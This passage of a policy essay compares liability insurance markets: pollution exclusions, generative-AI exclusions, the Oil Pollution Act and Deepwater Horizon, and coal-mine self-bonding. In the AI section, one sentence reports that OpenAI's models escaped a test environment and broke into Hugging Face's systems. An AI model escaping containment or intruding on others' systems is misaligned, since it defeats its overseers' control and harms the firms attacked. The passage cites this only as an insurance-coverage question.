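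Most American businesses carry a general liability policy, which pays when they injure someone or damage someone else's property. Before the early 1970s these policies had no pollution exclusion, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Coverage Under Comprehensive General Liability Policies*. From 1966 the standard version also covered "occurrences", so it paid for damage that happened while the policy was in force, no matter how much later the claim was made.

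Suppose a metal plater buried solvents in 1967 and they seeped into the groundwater for the next 15 years. When someone discovers the damage in 1983, the plater can claim on its policies from the late 1960s. The insurer set those premiums when burying solvents was usually legal and rarely led to a large bill. Superfund has since made the plater liable for the cleanup without proof of fault, so the insurer faces claims for a liability that did not exist when it sold the policies. Insurers fought many such claims, which is why most of what the insurers in RAND's first study spent on Superfund went to disputes.

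### The meaning of "sudden and accidental"

Insurers started limiting pollution cover before Superfund. PLUS (2025), an association of liability insurance professionals, quotes a 1970 exclusion that removed cover for pollution of land, air or water unless the release was "sudden and accidental". The exclusion entered the standard policy in 1973. In 1971 Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, pushed for a law banning all insurance of pollution liability.

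A burst tank plainly met the exception, but much of the pollution at Superfund sites had leaked out slowly. Insurers said "sudden" meant abrupt, while policyholders said it could simply mean unexpected. In the *Dimmitt* case, Florida's Supreme Court sided with the insurer, reasoning that if "sudden" meant only "unexpected", it would add nothing to "accidental". The Law Gazette reported that one judge, Grimes, had first sided with the policyholder, then switched sides and changed the result. Grimes admitted that a preference for making insurers bear the loss had perhaps swayed him at first.

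The highest courts of South Carolina and Rhode Island found the phrase ambiguous, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2009), and courts usually read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it. PropertyCasualty360's *A Discourse on the Pollution Exclusion* (2023) describes another court that took the same view of policies held by United Nuclear, a uranium company, and let it try to prove that its discharges qualified. Insurers therefore had to pay under the same wording in some states but not in others.

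In 1985 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard policies most American insurers use, deleted the exception. IRMI's *The Elusive Pollution Definition in the CGL Policy* attributes the change to confusion over the old wording and to the new exposure under Superfund. The revised form, which lawyers call the "absolute" pollution exclusion, came into use in 1986.

State regulators worried that the exclusion would also remove cover for claims that had little to do with the environment. An ISO manager told a New Jersey hearing, "It is not an absolute exclusion", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Beware of “Absolutes”* (2018). Insurers later cited the exclusion anyway against claims such as carbon monoxide poisoning from a faulty heater, and courts disagreed about those claims too.

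### Why insurers could not price the risk

Insurers set premiums by estimating future claims, usually from past ones. Retroactive liability makes those estimates unreliable, because a new law can raise the cost of things customers did decades ago, and insurers cannot go back and charge them more.

Joint and several liability adds a second unknown. A customer that sent 2% of the waste to a site with a $30m cleanup bill might owe $600,000 or the whole bill, and its insurer would have to pay up to the policy limit. To price that policy properly, the insurer would need to assess companies it had never insured.

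A change in the law also raises claims on thousands of policies at once, which undermines the usual advantage of selling many of them. Suppose the loss on each of *n* policies has a standard deviation of *σ*, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and the losses on any two policies have a correlation of *ρ*. The standard deviation of the average loss is then

*σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)*.

If an insurer sells 10,000 independent policies, the correlation *ρ* between their losses is zero. The average loss is then very predictable, and its standard deviation is only 1% of *σ*. If *ρ* is just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is about 32% of *σ*, and selling more policies barely reduces it. The insurer must then hold far more capital, charge far more or stay out of the market. Marine insurers likewise balked at issuing guarantees under the Oil Pollution Act.

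### Specialist cover and the fuel-tank evidence

The specialist pollution policies that replaced general cover had narrower terms. They typically covered only claims made while the policy was in force, so an insurer knew fairly soon what it owed and could raise its price or leave the market. Insurers also inspected sites before selling cover, often excluded contamination already there, and kept limits low. FindLaw notes that most businesses exposed to environmental liability had not bought a separate policy.

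Insurance for fuel tanks is an example of how such a market can develop. In the 1980s, private cover for leaks was scarce and expensive, and insurers often refused tanks that did not yet meet new federal standards. By the mid-1990s, several companies sold this cover. Yin and colleagues collected data on premiums that help to explain why leaks fell after Michigan closed its state fund and left tank owners to rely on private insurers.

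| Station with three tanks | Yearly premium quoted in 1997 |
|---|---|
| 1997 fibreglass tanks, double-walled pipes | $825 to $1,350 |
| 1991 coated steel tanks, corrosion protection | $1,250 to $1,500 |
| 1985 bare steel tanks, corrosion protection | $1,500 to $3,500 |
| 1975 bare steel tanks, no protection | $3,800 to $5,610 from two insurers; a third refused |

State funds typically charged $100 per tank, regardless of its condition. Under private insurance, an owner replacing a tank could spend about $3,000 more on a double-walled one and save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. At one insurer, a past leak added 10% to 20% to the premium. The state funds officially required owners to meet technical standards, but an EPA official told Yin and colleagues that administrators did not always withhold payment from owners who violated the standards, because cleanup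 was the administrators' priority.

One objection to the study is that owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues reply that hiding a leak was risky because Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of tanks a year, buyers normally tested a site before purchase, and the fine for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day. These are good reasons to doubt that concealment explains the result, although nobody had direct data on hidden leaks.

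### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Most business policies written before 2026 do not mention AI, so they may cover harm that it causes. Insurers call this "silent AI". In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO) published standard exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could use from January 2026. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that the main exclusion defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. That definition includes most chatbots and coding tools. Some insurers have written wider exclusions.

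| Exclusion | What it removes |
|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as libel) arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |
| W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Claims involving the use or development of AI, from policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties |

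The words "arising out of" may apply broadly. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

Berkley's wording goes further, barring claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this point in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

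It is not clear how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, counted 4,078 state regulatory filings for them by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, but a single filing may apply to many policies or to none. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, July 2026) reported that a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

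ISO has since begun work on exclusions for AI agents, which act with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS notes that a victim's cyber policy might not cover such an attack if the policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor.

### What cover remains

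A small specialist market has appeared, with terms much like those of the pollution market:

- Munich Re pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level.
- Testudo covers lawsuits over generative AI on a claims-made basis.
- Armilla covers errors and poor performance, up to $25m per customer.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50m, but only to customers that pass its safety standard, which outside testers check every quarter.

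Larger or more established insurers have also begun to add AI coverage to existing policies. CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026 and to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy that covers small and medium-sized businesses for harm by AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

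Frontier AI developers can buy more cover, but not nearly enough. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, five times that amount, to settle a single copyright case, and is using its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, but a captive holds mostly its parent's money. Developers also pass risk to customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, although it separately protects customers against intellectual property claims.

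### How far the comparison with pollution goes

Like pollution, AI can produce many claims from a single cause. Lyons describes a faulty AI inspection system that approves an entire defective production run, which turns one error into thousands of identical claims. A fault in a widely used model could lead to claims across thousands of unrelated companies. If it triggered full payment on 1,000 policies with limits of $25m each, insurers would owe $25bn. Low limits are therefore a sensible response to correlated risk, and more customers alone would not solve the problem.

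The absolute pollution exclusion followed years of expensive claims, but insurers are excluding AI before most of the losses they fear have occurred. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, on the "very limited claim activity to date". Some losses have already occurred, such as Anthropic's settlement, and the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. But most of these suits concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, whereas the broadest ISO form also excludes bodily injury and property damage.

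By excluding AI early, insurers avoid a repeat of Superfund, in which old policies had to cover a new liability. But the exclusions also mean that their policies will not pay victims of AI harm. And insurers that don't cover AI collect no claims data on it, so they learn little about what to charge. A CSIS paper proposes a national database of AI incidents to fill that gap, along with licensed bodies to verify how safely companies use AI. Insurers and academic sceptics support the database. The case for licensed verifiers deserves more caution, because Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, funded the paper.

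AI insurers, unlike insurers of fuel tanks, often cannot check what they are insuring. They may not know which models a customer uses or for what. Schwarcz and Wolff, two academics whose work CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and made only shallow demands on customers' security. The cyber insurance market still grew large. Abraham and Sharkey, two other insurance scholars, expect AI insurance to develop in the same way and think worries about whether AI risks can be insured are exaggerated. They may be right about the supply of cover, but a large market would not necessarily make AI safer.

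After 1986 many companies kept handling hazardous substances without specialist cover, including some that could never have paid for a serious accident. This casts doubt on CSIS's further argument that, for most businesses, an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. Insurers can keep uninsured companies out of a business only if the law, a lender or a customer requires cover, as the federal rules did for fuel tanks.

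## The Oil Pollution Act: capped liability, certificates of cover and two great spills

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a tanker cannot trade in American waters unless its owner has shown that it can pay for a spill. Superfund never barred uninsured factories from operating in this way. The Act also caps what most polluters owe. Congress passed it in response to the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, and the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 tested the cap.

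### From the Exxon Valdez to the 1990 Act

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11m gallons of crude oil. The Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994) explains that several federal laws dealt with oil spills at the time, but each was narrow. The Clean Water Act, for example, capped a tanker owner's liability at $150 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's volume), which comes to about $14m for the Exxon Valdez. Exxon spent about $2bn on the cleanup and another $900m to settle the federal and Alaskan governments' civil claims, sums that few other shipowners could have afforded.

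The new Act, which became law in August 1990, names a responsible party for each possible source of oil, such as the owner or operator of a ship or the leaseholder of an offshore well. Liability is strict, joint and several, with much the same defences as under Superfund. But the Act covers more kinds of loss than Superfund does. A fisherman or a hotel owner can claim lost profits, and a homeowner can claim for damaged property.

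Naming the responsible party in advance avoids many of the disputes that made Superfund expensive, because nobody has to trace waste dumped decades earlier. Daniel Sheehan, who ran the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center, testified in 1996 that the Act had led to little litigation (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility*, 1997). Sheehan was describing his own programme, but the explanation is plausible.

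A responsible party loses the cap if it was grossly negligent, or if it or its contractor caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the cleanup. States can impose their own liability without a limit.

In Shavell's model, the cap weakens a rich company's incentive to take precautions, much as being unable to pay would. Suppose an oil company with $10bn in assets has a 2% chance each year of a spill that would do $1bn of damage on top of the cleanup costs, and a $5m precaution would halve that chance. With no cap, the precaution saves the company an expected $10m a year in damages. With a cap of $75m, it saves only $750,000.

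The exceptions restore the incentive in some cases. If a federal rule requires the precaution, a company that skips it and has a spill as a result must pay the full $1bn. Skipping the precaution raises the yearly chance of a spill by one percentage point, so skipping it costs the company an expected $10m a year, as it would with no cap. Liability under the Act is strict up to the cap and depends largely on fault above it. A company still has little reason to pay for a useful precaution that no rule requires, unless skipping it would be grossly negligent or the precaution would save the company enough in cleanup costs.

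### Caps and certificates

The Coast Guard sets the caps for ships, ports and onshore facilities, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) sets them for offshore wells and platforms. Both agencies must adjust their caps for inflation at least every three years. The caps in the table come from the Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits of Liability* (2022) and BOEM (2023), and the offshore security figures come from BOEM's *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes*.

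| Source of the oil | Cap since 2023 | Proof of ability to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Double-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $2,500 per gross ton, or $21.5m if greater | Up to the cap |
| Smaller double-hulled tanker | $2,500 per gross ton, or $5.4m if greater | Up to the cap, if over 100 gross tons |
| Other ships | $1,300 per gross ton, or $1.1m if greater | Up to the cap, if over 300 gross tons |
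| Offshore well or platform | $167.8m for damages; no cap on cleanup costs | $35m to $150m on the federal shelf; from $10m elsewhere |
| Deepwater port | $725.7m, or $110.3m for the Louisiana Offshore Oil Port | Up to the cap |
| Onshore plant or pipeline | $725.7m | None |

Liability for a spill from a double-hulled tanker of 100,000 gross tons is capped at $250m for cleanup and damages combined. The tanker's operator must obtain a certificate of financial responsibility by showing the Coast Guard that it has insurance, a surety bond, a guarantee or enough assets of its own. With few exceptions, ships over 300 gross tons need a certificate, as does any vessel that transfers oil between ships offshore, according to the Coast Guard's *About Vessel Certification*. In January 2022 the Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* extended the requirement to all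 tank vessels over 100 gross tons.

The rules for offshore wells are weaker. The required security rises with the volume of the worst spill the site could produce, but only up to 105,000 barrels. The maximum of $150m is less than the cap on damages, and the operator also owes the whole cost of the cleanup.

### The trust fund

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays when the responsible party cannot be found, cannot pay or has reached its cap. A person with a claim must normally take it to the responsible party first. After the fund pays, the government tries to recover the money from the polluter if it knows who that is. Sheehan told Congress that in half the cases that drew on the fund, nobody knew who had spilled the oil.

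A tax on each barrel of crude oil and imported petroleum products has supplied most of the fund's money. It began at 5 cents in 1990 and later rose to 9 cents. Congress let it lapse from 1995 to 2006 and again in 2019. It expired for a third time on 31 December 2025 (IRS, 2026) and was still lapsed in June 2026, according to The Tax Adviser.

The latest lapse matters little for ordinary spills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund held $9.6bn in late 2024, up from $485m in 2006. It earned $362m in interest that year, more than Congress had recently been spending from it. But the fund can spend no more than $1.5bn on any one spill, including at most $750m for damage to natural resources (up from $1bn and $500m before 2022). The limits keep one disaster from emptying the fund, but they also mean it can't cover the full cost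 of the largest spills.

Like the Superfund taxes, the oil spill tax is no lower for companies that take more care. In 2011 the tax authorities decided that the tax does not apply to crude from oil sands, although the fund still pays for spills of it.

### The guarantors who refused, and the ones who appeared

The owners of most of the world's large ships insure their liabilities with protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers that belong to their members. When the Coast Guard proposed its rules for certificates in 1991, the clubs said they would not act as guarantors.

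The Act lets claimants sue a guarantor directly. The Coast Guard also barred guarantors from refusing to pay on the grounds that the shipowner had broken the terms of its policy. A guarantor has to pay even if the shipowner goes bankrupt before paying a claim, whereas a club may owe nothing in that case because it normally reimburses a member for claims the member has already paid.

The clubs had accepted similar duties since 1975 under an international convention on oil spills. But the convention's caps were lower and almost impossible to break, while a shipowner could easily lose its cap under American law. The clubs and Lloyd's of London, their main reinsurer, feared that American courts would then hold the guarantor liable without limit too. The Coast Guard found no support for this fear in the Act, which limits what a guarantor owes. It concluded that the clubs were really objecting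 to the Act itself.

Because the clubs dominated the market, many in the industry predicted that trade with the United States would stop. The Coast Guard went ahead in July 1994 and gave tankers until 28 December to comply. It expected other guarantors to come forward, but in September MarineLink's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda* reported that the two main candidates still had no approved scheme. Both were based in Bermuda, where a newspaper, The Royal Gazette, reported that a group of congressmen had asked President Clinton to delay the deadline.

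The new guarantors won approval in time. In December, West of England's *OPA 90* (1994) described their terms to the club's members.

| Guarantor | Largest guarantee | Who bears the loss after it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shoreline | $300m | Shoreline, whose members cover any shortfall; the shipowner may have to repay it after breaking its rules |
| Firstline | $300m | The shipowner, which must repay everything |
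| OPACLUB | $100m, with plans for $125m | The shipowner, which must repay everything and provide a letter of credit; other members share any shortfall |

Shoreline and Firstline required their customers to have club cover, so they expected to pay only if the club refused to pay and the shipowner could not. West of England still would not act as a guarantor, but it agreed to confirm to the new firms that its members were insured. In November 1996 the managers of three clubs helped to set up another guarantor, according to UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998).

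Tankers kept arriving after the deadline. Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping, which had shared the clubs' concerns, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "no train wreck". The Coast Guard's worst-case estimate for the cost of certificates had been $450m a year, but Sheehan put the actual cost at about $70m.

Horrocks and other industry witnesses still thought the money was wasted. Tankers typically had $700m of pollution cover from the clubs, which had an excellent record of paying, so owners were buying a second guarantee for the same spill. Sheehan replied that many vessels, especially barges, had no club cover. In January 1996 a barge spilled oil off Rhode Island, and its guarantor, the Water Quality Insurance Syndicate, quickly paid for cleanup and opened a claims office.

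The syndicate's president complained instead that guarantors had to pay even if a customer had lied to them. The syndicate might charge $200 to cover what the owner called a deck barge, then owe $10m because the vessel was carrying heavy oil. This rule is hard on insurers, but it protects the people whose beach is polluted and gives insurers a reason to check what they are insuring.

Certificates also cost small companies more than large ones. OMI Petrolink, a firm with about 75 employees that carried oil from large tankers to port, paid more than $1m for them in 1995. Its main competitor had enough assets to insure itself and paid no premium.

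The episode shows that cover can be available even after insurers threaten to withdraw. It is weaker evidence that guarantors would appear for a risk that nobody already insured, because the new guarantors were adding a promise to existing insurance with a long record of claims.

### Did the Act reduce spills?

The volume of oil spilled in American waters fell sharply after 1990. Coast Guard records show about 7.9m gallons spilled from all sources that year and less than 3.2m in every year from 1991 to 2000. A few large accidents dominate such totals, so luck may explain part of the fall, but luck alone is unlikely to explain ten lower years in a row.

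Liability's contribution is much harder to determine. The Act raised the caps, required double hulls on new tankers, made companies prepare for spills and increased penalties. These changes applied nationwide, so researchers have no unaffected states for comparison, the same problem they had with Superfund.

Spills also fell outside the United States. ITOPF, a spill-response organisation funded by shipowners, counted about 25 tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes a year worldwide in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s. Most of the decline came before the Act, and it continued in countries where shipowners' liability was lower. International rules required double hulls on new tankers from 1993, and many countries tightened port inspections.

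Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, studied accidents in American waters between 2001 and 2008 and found that a double hull reduced the amount spilled by 62% on average for tankers and 20% for tank barges. The hull rule therefore accounts for much of the later improvement.

But it cannot explain the drop in the early 1990s, because single-hulled tankers remained common for years and the last of them could carry oil in American waters until 2015. Changes in how companies ran their ships are a more likely explanation. Sheehan said Coast Guard inspectors were finding better-maintained fleets. But companies may have been responding to inspections, penalties or the publicity Exxon had received, as well as to liability.

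Liability affected who entered the trade. Horrocks said a handful of companies still refused to carry heavy oils to the United States in 1996 because they might face unlimited claims. The certificates seem to have had less influence on how owners built their ships. Firstline charged a tanker at least $25,000 for each of its first 20 calls a year and gave a 15% discount for a double hull. At the minimum rate, 20 calls cost $500,000 a year, so the discount saved the owner $75,000, while a second hull could add millions of dollars to the price of a large tanker.

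Liability probably made shipowners more careful, but these figures do not show by how much.

### Deepwater Horizon and the $75m cap

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. More than 100m gallons of oil escaped from BP's well over 87 days. BP owed the full cost of the cleanup, but the Act capped damages from an offshore well at $75m, a figure nobody had adjusted for inflation since 1990.

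| Deepwater Horizon in figures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cap on damages | $75m |
| Most security the offshore rules could require | $150m |
| Most the trust fund could spend on one spill | $1bn |
| BP's civil settlement with the federal, state and local governments | $20.8bn |
| Total paid by BP and other responsible parties, in 2018 dollars | About $67bn |

A court approved the $20.8bn settlement in April 2016. It included up to $8.8bn for damage to natural resources, based mainly on the cost of restoring them, and up to $5.9bn for the economic losses of state and local governments. The $75m cap covers both kinds of damage, which together came to almost 200 times that limit. Businesses and residents had separate claims. A further $5.5bn was a pollution penalty, which the cap doesn't affect.

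BP promised early on to pay all legitimate claims rather than try to rely on the cap. It set up a $20bn fund in June 2010 under pressure from the White House, and formally waived the cap in court that October. It had strong reasons to do this, since it wanted to keep working in the Gulf and would lose the cap anyway if the government proved gross negligence or a breach of safety rules. A federal judge did not find BP grossly negligent until September 2014, so without the waiver many people might have waited more than four years to learn whether BP owed them anything beyond the first $75m.

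The waiver had value only because BP could pay. BP suspended its dividend for the rest of 2010 and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets. Its partners in the well were also liable for the spill. Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, owned a quarter of the well and paid BP $4bn in 2011 to settle their dispute. MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui, owned a tenth and paid about $1.1bn.

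If the well had belonged to a company with no partners and $500m in total, including its insurance, that company could have paid no more than $500m, even if it had lost its liability cap at once. The trust fund could have added $1bn, bringing the total to about 2% of the $67bn. Some of the $67bn was penalties, which would not have gone to people with claims, but most of the cleanup and damage would still have gone unpaid or fallen on taxpayers. The fund's present limit would raise the total to only $2bn. The Congressional Research Service notes that a similar spill involving different companies could turn out very differently.

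Such a company would also have been judgment-proof, so it would have had little reason to pay for precautions that BP would have found worthwhile. But BP's record shows that companies with a lot to lose are not always careful.

### Attempts to lift the cap

Within weeks of the explosion, Robert Menendez, a senator from New Jersey, proposed raising the $75m cap to $10bn. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and James Inhofe of Oklahoma blocked quick votes on the proposal in May 2010. In July the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have removed the cap, but the Senate never voted on it. A presidential commission on the spill recommended in January 2011 that Congress raise both the cap and the amount of security, but Congress raised neither.

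The industry and its supporters argued that smaller companies would be unable to insure against a liability of $10bn or more, which would leave the Gulf to a few large companies that could cover their own losses. This argument has some merit. OMI Petrolink had made a similar complaint about ship certificates, and less competition might raise the price of oil and leases.

But the argument applies more to security than to the cap. A company with $500m cannot lose more than that, whether the cap is $75m or $10bn, so a higher cap alone would change little for it after a very large spill. Its investors would have more at stake in a medium-sized spill, which the company could pay for. Requiring $10bn of insurance, however, could force the company out, even if its wells were worth more than their expected harm. Shavell's work on compulsory insurance suggests a compromise of requiring cover above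 $150m but below the cost of the worst possible spill.

Since then the cap has risen only with inflation. BOEM (2014) raised it to $133.65m, which means inflation had cut the real value of the original $75m by more than 40%. In 2023 BOEM set the cap at $167.8m, which it described as the most it could allow without new legislation.

In February 2026 the agency narrowed what guarantors must cover. Its existing forms make a guarantor liable for any incident that occurred on or before the day its cover ended, which could include one that began before the cover started. Under BOEM's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility for Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2026), guarantors that use the revised forms will be liable only for incidents that first occur while their cover is in force. This makes the risk easier to price, since a new guarantor won't be liable for older leaks. But if a slow leak appears after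 an operator has changed guarantors, claimants will have to establish when it began before they know which guarantor owes them money.

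## Coal mines and the failure of self-bonding

A surface coal mine is certain to leave damage, whereas the spill that a tanker owner's security covers may never happen. The operator strips off soil and rock to reach the coal, and someone then has to fill the pit and replant it. Before 1977 many companies left without doing so. By 2017 the government had spent about $3.9bn on the land they abandoned, and at least $10.2bn of work remained, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

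The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 made operators guarantee in advance that they would reclaim the land they mined. But it let states accept a self-bond, the operator's own promise to pay, from companies that looked financially strong. In 2015 and 2016 three of the largest went bankrupt with about $2.3bn in self-bonds outstanding.

### No permit without a bond

An operator must have an approved plan for restoring the land (reclamation) and then file a bond before the regulator issues a permit. In most coal states the regulator is a state agency supervised by the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE). The regulator sets the bond amount, which must be enough for it to finish the reclamation itself if the operator defaults.

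The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* lets the regulator release the bond in three stages:

1. It can return 60% once the operator has filled and regraded the land and controlled the drainage.
2. It can return more once plants are growing, but must keep enough to pay someone else to replant.
3. It can return the rest when all the work is complete and the operator has looked after the plants for at least 5 years, or 10 in dry regions.

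An operator that has deposited $10m therefore gets $6m back once it has moved the earth, so it has a good reason to do this promptly. A self-bonded operator has deposited nothing and has much less to gain from finishing early.

The other accepted forms are surety bonds and collateral, such as cash or a letter of credit. To self-bond, a company or its guarantor must have been in business for five years and meet one of three tests:

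- a credit rating of A or higher;
- a tangible net worth of at least $10m;
- fixed assets in the United States of at least $20m.

A company using either of the last two tests must also have liabilities of no more than 2.5 times its net worth and current assets of at least 1.2 times its current liabilities. Its self-bonds cannot exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States, so a company with $411m of self-bonds needs at least $1.64bn of tangible net worth there. If it stops meeting the tests, it has 90 days to find other security. If it doesn't find any, it must stop mining and start reclaiming the land.

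Like the financial test for hazardous waste sites, these tests rely on past accounts. GAO also heard that a state might not know how much a company had self-bonded in other states, which makes the 25% limit hard to enforce. When OSMRE wrote the rules in 1983, it wanted regulators to be able to apply them without hiring financial experts, but by 2018 its officials thought that assessing the finances of large coal companies often required an expert.

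### Three bankruptcies in nine months

Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Alpha had about $676m in self-bonds, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, including more than $240m in West Virginia, according to Sierra Club (2016). Insurance Journal (2016) reported Peabody's total and its settlements with three states. Earthjustice's *Environmental Groups Applaud Decision to Replace Self-Bonding with Stronger Protections* gives the figure for Arch.

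| Company | Self-bonds | What the states secured during the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $676m, including $411m in Wyoming and over $240m in West Virginia | Wyoming: a priority claim of $61m. West Virginia: $39m in financial commitments |
| Arch | $485.5m in Wyoming | A temporary deal with Wyoming |
| Peabody | $1.14bn, mostly in Wyoming | Wyoming $127m, New Mexico $32m, Indiana $17m |

In 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411m of self-bonds. Alpha went bankrupt without doing so, and under the rules its mines should then have closed. But closing them would have cut off the income needed for reclamation, as at Safety-Kleen's waste sites, and Wyoming might have recovered nothing if Alpha had gone into liquidation.

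The state therefore let Alpha keep mining without valid security. Coal Age's *Alpha Works with Wyoming Regulators on Self-Bonding Deal* reports that Wyoming would go ahead of other creditors for $61m, 15% of what Alpha had promised, and in return would neither revoke Alpha's permits nor ask for more security. Peabody's three settlements also came to about 15% of its self-bonds.

The federal Interior Department had a stronger threat. It said it would block the transfer of Alpha's federal coal leases unless secured bonds replaced the self-bonds, according to the Wyoming Mining Association's *Bankruptcy court approves Alpha Natural Resources bankruptcy plan, ends self-bonding*. A new company, Contura, took over the Wyoming mines and obtained private bonds for more than $400m, about 17 months after Wyoming's order. Arch's bankruptcy plan required it to replace all its Wyoming self-bonds. By October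 2017, the Interior Department reported that all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to.

### Why the promises failed together

When one mining company fails in a healthy industry, a competitor can buy its mines and take on the duty to reclaim them. But in 2015 the price of coal had fallen for everyone, so the mines were worth less, and several of the obvious buyers were in trouble themselves.

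The financial tests gave little protection against this. Suppose a company has mines and other assets worth $5bn and owes $3bn. Its net worth is $2bn, so it can self-bond up to $500m. If a fall in the coal price cuts the value of its assets by 40%, its net worth falls to zero and it no longer qualifies.

Accepting self-bonds from several companies did not spread the risk much either. Alpha, Arch and Peabody accounted for about $1.6bn of the $2.1bn of self-bonds in Wyoming, according to the Wyoming Mining Association's *Alpha out of bankruptcy*. All three companies' ability to pay for cleanup depended on the price of coal, and insurers limit their cover when risks are correlated in this way.

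### Patriot Coal and the permits nobody wanted

Companies can also pass the tests by moving their obligations to another company. Suppose a coal group has assets of $6bn and liabilities of $4.5bn. Its liabilities are three times its net worth, which exceeds the limit of 2.5, so it fails. It then spins off its older mines with $1.5bn of assets and $1.4bn of liabilities. The parent's ratio falls to 2.2, so the parent passes without reclaiming any land. The older mines' obligations now belong to a company with a net worth of $100m.

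Peabody made a similar separation in 2007, when it spun off Patriot Coal with mines in Appalachia and large obligations to retired miners. Patriot later bought mines that had belonged to Arch, then went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015. More than 100 of its permits passed to ERP Environmental Fund, which laid off its whole workforce in March 2020 and abandoned the sites. Mining Connection reported that reclaiming them would cost more than $230m and that surety bonds covered about $125m.

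Peabody's self-bonds covered none of this because it no longer owned the mines. The same history has led to a dispute over benefits for miners with black lung disease. Arch sold its subsidiary Apogee in 2005, and later owners went bankrupt. *McCuskey and 12 states ask U.S. Supreme Court to review who pays* (McElhinny, 2026) reports that West Virginia and 12 other states want the Court to decide whether the benefits must be paid by Arch and Apogee or by a federal fund.

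### GAO's advice and the federal response

In August 2016 OSMRE advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds until the coal market recovered, and a month later it announced plans to revise its rules. The Trump administration withdrew the advice in 2017 and said it would reconsider whether the rules needed changing.

GAO recommended in March 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonding. Coal was the only energy or mining industry it had reviewed in which federal rules still allowed self-bonding; the Bureau of Land Management had ended it for hardrock mines in 2001. The Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation. A bill to abolish self-bonds died in committee in 2024, and in February 2026 GAO could find no successor bill in the current Congress. Federal rules still allowed self-bonds in July 2026.

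The amount at risk had nevertheless fallen, from $3.86bn of self-bonds in 2016, by the Sierra Club's count, to $1.2bn in 2017. Regulators held $10.2bn of security in total in 2017, of which $7.8bn was surety bonds.

GAO also examined how well bonds of all kinds had worked. Operators forfeited more than 450 between mid-2007 and mid-2016. Excluding states' pooled schemes, the money was enough in 52% of cases and too little in 22%, and regulators did not yet know about the rest. A common cause of shortfalls is polluted water that needs treatment for decades. Regulators cannot approve a mine that they expect to cause such pollution, so the original bond never includes the cost of treatment. By the time they discover the problem, the mine may have little income left.

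### When sureties and pools depend on coal too

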